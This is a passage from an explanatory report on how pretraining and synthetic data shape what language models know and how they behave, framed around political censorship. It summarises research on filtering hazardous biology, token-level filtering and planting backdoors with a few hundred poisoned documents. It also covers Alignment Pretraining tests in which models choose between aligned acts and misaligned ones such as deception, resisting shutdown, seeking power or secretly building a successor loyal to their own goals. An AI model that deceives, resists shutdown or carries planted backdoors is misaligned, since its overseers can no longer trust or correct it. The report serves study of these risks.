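For the main part of the corpus, the developers split the articles into passages. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 writes about a hundred questions for each passage. A program randomly chooses the kind of question, its difficulty, style and language, and the type of user, because a model otherwise keeps writing similar questions. A search program adds a related passage from elsewhere in the collection. A second model receives the question and both passages, and writes some reasoning and an answer. The developers call this back-translation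 because it starts from the information in the answer and works back to a question. In a fifth of cases, the right response is a refusal, a correction or an expression of doubt. Other programs add exercises such as arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

The developers trained their Baguettotron models only on this text and skipped the usual post-training. The 600-million-parameter model processed 158 billion tokens. It scored 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended tests, although Qwen3-0.6B had processed more than 200 times as much text.

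They also trained identical models with the same compute on English Wikipedia and on a collection of educational PDFs, then gave these models brief post-training. The SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. This comparison favors SYNTH, which consists entirely of the kinds of exercise found in the tests, while the other models saw such exercises only briefly, during post-training. Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite result using different tests and only 21 billion training tokens. SYNTH scored 10.0, against 13.8 for DCLM and 11.8 for the higher-quality part of FineWeb.

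Comparing models at equal training compute also leaves out the computation used to write the corpus. If models with about 12 billion parameters wrote all 80 billion tokens, writing them took roughly three times as much computation as training the 600-million-parameter model.

The models have little knowledge of subjects outside their seed collection. The developers asked their largest one, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion parameters, about subjects with Wikipedia articles inside and outside the collection. It declined to answer for 20 percent of the subjects inside and 67 percent of those outside. When it did answer, 82 percent of its checkable claims were correct for subjects inside the collection, compared with 62 percent for those outside. A web-trained model with about as many active parameters declined only 7 percent of the outside subjects and was correct 81 percent of the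 time.

### Approving a seed instead of a corpus

This method suggests an answer to the argument that an authority could never read enough text to train a good model. Reading SYNTH's 80 million seed tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 4,000 hours, or a year's work for two full-time readers. An authority could approve every sentence of such a seed and then have a model expand it. The authority could also use the method to add its own account of a subject to an existing model. The Pleias developers did something similar for telecommunications, expanding 93 million tokens of standards and articles into 460 million. Further training on the expanded text raised their model's score on a telecommunications test from 41.6 to 56.7 percent.

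But the authority would then have approved only the seed, not the text the model learns from. Reading the expanded corpus would take about 2,000 full-time readers a year. If nobody reads it, the authority has to trust the generator, which learned to write from the open web. The models that wrote SYNTH's questions and answers were built from web-trained models and learned the task from a frontier model's examples. Kandpal and colleagues kept synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

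Even a small generator can be trained on a very large amount of text. In the experiments of Niklaus and colleagues, the smallest generator whose output clearly beat the web text was SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters. *It's All Training* lists its training text as 4 trillion tokens, which is 50,000 times the size of SYNTH's seed.

How much of the generator's learning reaches the synthetic text seems to depend on the kind of learning. Facts are the easiest to keep out, because the developer can require every answer to follow from an approved passage. If much of Gemma's wide knowledge had entered SYNTH, the models trained on it should have known more about subjects outside the seed. This test is not conclusive, because the corpus also taught the models to decline when unsure, and correct claims about outside subjects could have come from either the generator or related seed articles. Less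 strict methods do let facts in. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription models, which only had to copy old pages, sometimes inserted modern facts.

Modern style enters these models more easily. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers during post-training, and the 7-billion-parameter version then answered in numbered lists like those on websites. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a modern model to imitate old prose is not enough, because its choice of words remains modern even when it mentions no modern facts. They therefore accepted an answer for post-training only if a program confirmed that all its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a single historical passage. The resulting model lost slightly more often than it won against GPT-1900, a smaller historical model that had learned from modern answers written without this restriction.

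It is much less clear whether political attitudes pass into models through such text. The experiments with synthetic text measured loss, factual knowledge and test scores, not political attitudes. Luo and colleagues say their tests could miss social values from after 1913, which are hard to detect. A word rule like theirs could not guarantee that the text is free of political attitudes, because a generator can still include some approved facts and omit others.

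An authority could try to train the generator on approved text as well. Kim and colleagues give some reasons to think this might work with enough text and compute. In their experiments, a student model five times larger gained more from the same generator, which suggests that rephrasing does more than pass on a stronger model's knowledge. They also cite a case in which Llama 3.1 8B learned facts better by training on its own rewrites. But that model could already rewrite well because it had been trained on the web, and Kim and colleagues found it too expensive to train a capable generator from scratch.

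The nearest existing attempt is by Luo and colleagues, who trained TypewriterLM to write questions for historical passages and kept 287,860 of the resulting pairs. But Claude wrote the thousand example questions used in that training, and another language model chose which pairs to keep. The answers also kept to the wording of the old books, so the method turned existing text into exercises and added little to it. Freer generation would add more, but the new material would have to come from the model generating it.

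## Experiments that remove a subject from the corpus

A developer who wants a model not to know about one subject can remove the text about it and keep the rest, whereas a license rule or a cutoff date affects the whole corpus. Researchers have tried this mostly with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or with harmless stand-ins for it. They train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then compare the two to see whether the second still learns the subject from pages the filter missed.

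### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons but are otherwise normal. They were mainly concerned with open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps of such training undid the safeguards that developers add in post-training. A model that never learned the information should be harder to misuse.

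O'Brien and colleagues measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless material close to the hazardous kind. Anyone can score 46 percent on the original set by always choosing the longest of the four answers. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the choices are never shown to the model together. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

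Their filter first searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, go straight into the corpus. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those that seem to be about the hazardous subject. It learned from about 198,000 labeled documents, including papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because relevant information on the web is often not written like a paper. Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the language model.

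Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion from a smaller collection with more scientific and instructional material. The strictest filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which is 8.4 percent of documents in the main collection and 9.4 percent in the smaller one. The table gives scores in percent for each combination, and the last column averages four general tests.

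| Filter on the main collection | Filter on the smaller collection | Hazardous biology, choices shown together | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
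| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

On the harder test, the filtered models score close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so by that measure they have almost no knowledge of the removed subject. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they keep between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from spotting likely answers, since it disappears when the models cannot compare the choices.

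General ability hardly changed. The largest gains in the last column come mostly from one reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering helps.

The filters remove far more than the hazardous text. The classifier gives each document a probability of being about the subject, and the researchers set it to remove any document above about 1 percent. With the threshold at 50 percent, it would remove only 0.9 percent of the main collection, compared with 8.4 percent for the blocklist alone, so most of the documents the blocklist flags are probably harmless. The researchers accepted this to miss as little hazardous text as possible, and a developer with plenty of text can do the same without running short.

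However, biology is unusually easy to separate from other subjects by vocabulary. The blocklist consists of scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, while the names of a city square, a politician or a month appear in many unrelated documents. A blocklist for a political event would remove much more harmless text, or leave more documents for the classifier to sort.

### Teaching the subject back

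O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily the finished models could learn the missing subject by training them on papers about it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with only post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the activity inside the network when a model processes hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to quickly make circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

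The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text on the subject, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together. This difficulty would mostly disappear for a censored political event, because books and articles about it are usually easy to find abroad. Topic filtering would then protect an open model less well than in these experiments.

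Someone can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract but hard for a non-expert without it. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers first trained a model on the subject and then gave it the abstracts. A web search could supply the missing text too.

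O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage for closed models, because a company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database on the restricted subject.

They also tried to replace the missing information with false information by adding papers that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. This did not reliably suppress the knowledge more than filtering alone, and further training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers, because they were rewritten one at a time, did not form a coherent false account and still familiarized the model with the subject's vocabulary. An authority that wants to replace an event with an invented version may have to write a consistent body of text about it.

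### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter discards harmless text along with the hazardous passages, and it misses short hazardous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. A model can still learn from those short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping neighboring subjects such as biology. They chose medicine because models small enough for their budget learn so little about dangerous subjects that the effect of removing those subjects would be too small to measure. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

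Labeling single tokens by hand would take far too long, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. Claude described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a check on the quality of the descriptions. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. Neighboring tokens that activate at least one then count as medical too, so the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

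Labeling a whole corpus this way would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on a sample of 8.2 million labeled tokens and used it to label the rest. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

They tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its predictions of them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads the token.

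Both did better than a document filter. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, the researchers varied the share of text filtered between 3 and 50 percent. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, filtering tokens raised the loss on biology papers by less than filtering documents did.

The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. The two methods differed more clearly when the models had to write answers. Token filtering reduced correctness on common health questions at least tenfold, while document filtering reduced it less. Some answers were fluent but false, and others repeated a single word over and over.

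### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as a compute slowdown. They estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text, then divide the filtered model's training compute by that estimate. For the largest models, the slowdown is about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

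At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trains on 36 billion tokens, which takes

6 × (1.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

Dividing by 7,000 leaves 5.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, enough to train a model with about 21 million parameters on 430 million tokens. The filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model roughly one eightieth its size. With document filtering and a 30-fold slowdown, it would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

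The smallest models in the experiment had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any the researchers trained. Loss may also overstate how much medical knowledge a model lacks, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities even where it has learned something about the subject. This is one reason the researchers also used exams and written answers.

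A separate test measured how hard it would be to restore the knowledge, which the slowdown also doesn't measure. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until the models caught up with the unfiltered one. They compared these with an unfiltered model that had gone through RMU, a method for erasing knowledge after pretraining. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much medical text as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as much.

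The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. The results therefore don't establish that the same filter would work even better on a trillion-parameter model.

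### Filtering with imperfect labels

The final token classifier disagrees with the original labels for about 11 percent of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random to find out how much such errors matter. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering its threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the text on the subject, along with a lot of harmless text. In the experiments, larger models could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, although low thresholds made every model somewhat worse at them.

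Fine-grained labels helped but were not essential. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents could pick out medical tokens, and models trained on the resulting text learned only slightly more medicine than they did with fine-grained labels. The researchers also trained a large classifier on labels from a small, weak one. The large classifier was more accurate than the small one at classifying tokens but less accurate at classifying documents.

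This makes token filtering more practical for a censor, who could start from documents marked only as acceptable or unacceptable. But the filtering would probably work less well on political viewpoints, which differ from each other in vocabulary much less than medicine differs from other subjects.

### Responding to questions about the missing subject

Developers would usually rather have a model decline a question on a forbidden subject than answer with nonsense. Filtering seemed like it might make declining harder, since models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing toxicity.

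Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with individual tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing ordinary questions noticeably more often. The model trained on text with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

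The researchers think the model with removed tokens has an easier task because it only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't, whereas a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that used the filtered models' internal activity could separate medicine from other subjects but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

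A model trained this way can probably learn to refuse every request about a missing subject. It would be less suited to a policy that treats parts of that subject differently, such as one that allows a single official account of one protest and refuses questions about another.

### What developers have removed

By 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. In August 2025, Anthropic published a fuller account of one experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

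They compared six ways of finding the harmful text, using sample documents that Claude had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. They used the smaller model because running Claude over the entire corpus would have cost too much.

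Chen and colleagues also tried adding Claude as a second step, but a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. They think real web pages differ too much from the samples they had used to compare the classifiers. A high score on sample documents is therefore poor evidence that a filter will keep a model from learning a subject.

With the filter they chose, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. The unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, scored little better than guessing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter would lower a strong model's score. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced scores in ordinary chemistry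 and biology. Anthropic's fellowship program later supported Rathi's work on token filtering, which is the closest thing to a published follow-up.

Moonshot has reported the effect of filtering on a model in public use, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3 released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the new model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general text for a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a group of security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

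It then ran its own test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3.

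Outside tests in December confirmed that the released model is still good at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, on simulated company networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two of ten. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. Neither model got through the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had.

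Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing an open model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It had not promised to remove the skill. The results are consistent with that aim, but they also show how much of a skill can remain after a developer removes the most obviously related material.

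### Why skills survive filtering better than facts

A specialized fact about a pathogen is precise and usually appears in few documents. If a filter removes those documents, the model has little chance of learning the fact from general biology. Exploiting a flaw in a program, by contrast, mostly requires abilities that have other uses. A model has to read code, work out how the code will behave with unexpected input, form a guess and test it. It practices these abilities when it fixes ordinary bugs, so it can still learn much of the skill from general programming text and exercises after the security material is removed.

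A developer could remove the skill more thoroughly by removing text about programming too. The historical models trained on text from before 1931 could write only the simplest programs, and they would presumably be very bad at hacking. But few customers would want a modern model that could barely program.

Rathi and Radford describe a related problem with all classifiers of this kind. Their filter detects text that contains knowledge of a subject, but a developer wants to remove all text that makes the model better at it. Some of that text may never mention the subject. For example, a debugging exercise could improve a model's hacking without containing anything a security filter would flag.

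Moonshot's test gives the model the program's source code and a short hint about the flaw. It therefore resembles the biology questions with the abstract in the prompt, on which filtered models also did well. A test of whether the model could recall particular flaws might have shown a larger drop.

The Kimi result is only partial evidence about facts and skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Maier infers that it uses the same pretrained base as Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training and left any security writing in the original pretraining text. Filtering from the beginning might have reduced the score more.

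Political censorship involves both kinds of learning. The date, place and death toll of a massacre are facts, and a good topic filter could plausibly keep them out of the corpus. Comparing two accounts of an event, or noticing what an official statement omits, takes reading and reasoning skills that a model learns from almost any text. Attitudes may be a third case. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is less effective against tendencies such as toxicity, because a model can show them without precise knowledge.

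### Working out a missing fact from hints

A model may also infer a fact that no remaining document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model further using only the distances between an unnamed city and several well-known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, even with no distances in the prompt. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

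A model that reads medical words as context might still learn something about what they mean, even if it never has to predict them. This is one reason Rathi and Radford tried removing tokens as well as masking them. Their results fit this concern. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the model trained with masked tokens needed less than a quarter as much medical text as the model trained with those tokens removed.

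A major political event leaves many more traces in a corpus than one unnamed city does. Even if every account of a massacre were removed, the corpus could still mention the foreign sanctions that followed, officials who suddenly lost their posts, and a square that the police close on the same day each year. None of the filtering experiments tested whether a model could reconstruct an event from such traces. Larger models are probably better at this, and a user could help by mentioning several of the traces in one question.

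To guard against this, a censor would have to remove the traces too, and with them part of the period's diplomatic, economic and legal history. Cowen asked about this surrounding material in 2023. The biology experiments give little guidance on how much removing it would harm a model, since a model can do without a few thousand specialized papers more easily than without the recent history of a large country.

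## Experiments that change a model's attitudes through its corpus

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering would work less well on a model's tendencies than on precise facts. O'Brien later worked with another group on models' tendency to deceive people, resist being shut down or seek power when they have the chance. This behavior worries AI developers, who call it misaligned. Novels, films and technical essays describe many machines that behave this way, and a model trained on these descriptions might learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same.

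Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models on corpora that differed in their content about AI. As in *Deep Ignorance*, the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and a smaller collection of 50 billion.

### Removing text about AI and adding more

For one model, the researchers removed almost everything about AI from the corpus. Their software flagged any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "kills" or "deceives". They wanted a list of terms that would catch all 230 documents about hostile machines in a hand-labeled sample while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. The finished list flagged 9.3 percent of the main collection. Much of the flagged text was ordinary writing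 about machine learning, and one document was a podcast transcript whose guest imagined a war between humans and another intelligent species. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus.

For two other models, the researchers kept the web text and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of the tokens. The documents included research papers, news articles and stories, and each describes an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI acts as its developers would want in one set but not in the other. Each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

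The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not the other 1,503, which come from a textbook. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The post-trained models had a system prompt telling them that they were an AI assistant.

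| Training text | Before, covered scenarios | Before, new scenarios | After, covered scenarios | After, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

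Before post-training, the aligned examples alone lowered the rate by about 35 points. The filter alone lowered it by 14 to 18 points, although it affected nine times as much text. Adding the filter to the aligned examples lowered the rate by at most another 5 points before post-training and by less than 2 points after it.

The effect of the filter is also less certain. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent may partly reflect poor comprehension of the questions. It also chose answers by their position more often than the other models did, which would pull its score toward 50 percent because the researchers averaged over both answer orders.

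Tice and colleagues suggest that adding text worked better than filtering because the filtered model had seen almost no examples of an AI making a high-stakes decision. The added examples of aligned behavior often describe the tempting option and the reasons to reject it.

This makes adding text look like the easier method for a government, which would not have to find every hostile page among billions and could have a model write most of the new text. Adding text did slightly reduce general ability in the experiment, where the average score on seven tests fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of this drop may be chance.

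The added text seems to need to be about the behavior it is meant to change. Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific decisions. Even those documents had little effect on the model's results on a general personality test, so a government that added praise of one policy might not change the model's answers about others.

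### What survives post-training

Post-training used about two million example conversations, then about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After it, the model with aligned examples still made far fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. When the system prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with aligned examples made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time on covered scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

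This is a fairly weak test of whether the effect survives post-training, because the safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic language and hardly dealt with deception or power-seeking, the behaviors in the questions. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have narrowed the gap between the models.

The researchers then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all of the main models, including the one pretrained with aligned examples, gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

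A developer can add the text late. In another version, the researchers continued training a pretrained model on a billion tokens, half of them from aligned examples. Its rate of misaligned choices on covered scenarios fell to 0.9 percent, then rose to 14.4 percent after post-training. The 14.4 percent rate is close to the 12.4 percent for the model that had aligned examples throughout, and this version used less than a tenth as much added text.

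Misaligned examples had a less predictable effect. Adding them late raised the rate to 73.5 percent, well above guessing, and it was still 47.5 percent after post-training. But the model trained on such examples throughout pretraining ended up at 26.8 percent, lower than the unfiltered model's 41 percent. Text that shows unwanted behavior may therefore make the behavior easier to train away.

### Why some toxic text can help

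Earlier work on toxic language suggests a possible explanation. Models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing toxicity, as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also reports. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that recognizes toxicity better is also easier to correct.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus, depending on the model. The amount of web text stayed the same, so any difference came from the added posts. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, until its share of the corpus reached 20 percent.

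The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the toxicity. One was steering, in which they found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity away from the toxic side while the model wrote. The table compares the model trained only on filtered web text with the one whose corpus was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text indicates damage to general ability.

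| Treatment | Toxicity, web text only | Toxicity, with 4chan | Loss, web text only | Loss, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

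With every treatment, the model trained on 4chan ended up less toxic than the model trained only on web text. It was less toxic after weak steering than the other model was after strong steering, and weak steering did much less damage. Its advantage was small, however, when the researchers only trained the models on good answers. When the share of 4chan text rose above 10 percent, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below the other model's.

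Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. It has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap of a concept i as

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

where v<sub>i</sub> is a vector of length one that points in the concept's direction, and j runs over all the other concepts. If E<sub>i</sub> is close to 1, some other concept lies along almost the same line, and pushing against one disturbs the other. If it is close to 0, a developer can suppress the concept with little side effect.

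In a tiny network with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, the overlap of a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers gave the network more examples of it. The evidence from the billion-parameter models is less direct. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity to detect toxic text were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, for the model trained on the most 4chan text. A few parts of that model were especially good at detecting it.

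If political viewpoints work the same way, removing every text that expresses an unwanted view could make the view harder to suppress later. A model trained without examples of a separatist argument might fail to recognize one in a user's question, or might repeat a mild version of it. A censor might get better control by keeping some examples and training the model to reject them.

The model trained without medical words did learn more easily to refuse medical questions, but it could recognize them by their unfamiliar words, and political views seldom involve such words. Keeping examples of an unwanted view also has a disadvantage for open models, because the view stays in the parameters and someone else could bring it out again with further training.

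Toxicity is mostly a matter of tone, though, and a program can score it fairly consistently. These experiments did not test whether a political viewpoint has a comparable direction inside a model, or whether examples would make that direction clearer.

### A few hundred documents

The experiments above added hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, but much smaller amounts can change a model in narrower ways. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the corpora of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

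The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. The researchers had thought more clean text might dilute the planted documents, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to have roughly canceled out.

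In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They needed about as many planted examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The experiments did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

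A backdoor is also easier to plant than an opinion, because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus and so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently. A few hundred documents praising a well-known politician would be outnumbered by millions of others about the same person. Planted text is likely to have more influence on obscure subjects, which few other documents cover.

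### What a 99 percent filter misses

The same reasoning applies to unwanted documents that a filter fails to catch. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, about as large as Poolside's, and a classifier that catches 99 percent of unwanted text. The amount left is

30 trillion × (share of the corpus that is unwanted) × 0.01

The table works this out for several shares, using the average length of the planted documents, 1,680 tokens.

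| Share of corpus that is unwanted | Unwanted tokens | Tokens missed | Documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 billion | 3 billion | 1.8 million |
| 0.1% | 30 billion | 300 million | 180,000 |
| 0.01% | 3 billion | 30 million | 18,000 |
| 0.0001% | 30 million | 300,000 | 180 |

The classifier would leave fewer than 250 unwanted documents only if the corpus started with no more than 42 million unwanted tokens, or about one token in 700,000. If 0.1 percent of the corpus were unwanted, the classifier would have to catch 99.9986 percent of the unwanted text to leave that few.

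If the classifier also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless text, it removes about 300 billion harmless tokens. If 0.1 percent of the corpus were unwanted, it would remove about ten harmless tokens for every unwanted token in the corpus.

This doesn't mean that 250 missed documents would give a model a forbidden opinion. In the first row of the table, the missed text makes up 0.01 percent of the corpus, a hundredth of the share that Tice and colleagues added to change their models' choices. A fixed amount of text is enough to create a backdoor even in a larger corpus, but Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether the same is true of changing a model's choices.

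The effect of the text a filter misses probably depends on what else remains in the corpus. If the corpus still contains many approved accounts of an event, a few thousand critical ones may have little influence. But if the censor has removed every other account of the event, the model can learn about it only from the missed documents, much as it learns about a trigger phrase only from the documents that contain it.

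The calculation also assumes that a classifier could in principle recognize everything harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

Synthetic text can also carry a preference that a censor could not detect by reading every line. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

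### Larger models and more realistic tests

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* perform about as well as Llama 2 from 2023, and choosing between two written actions is much easier than carrying one out. Larger developers have since tried similar methods on stronger models, mostly during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned examples from Tice and colleagues, another on the same amount of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

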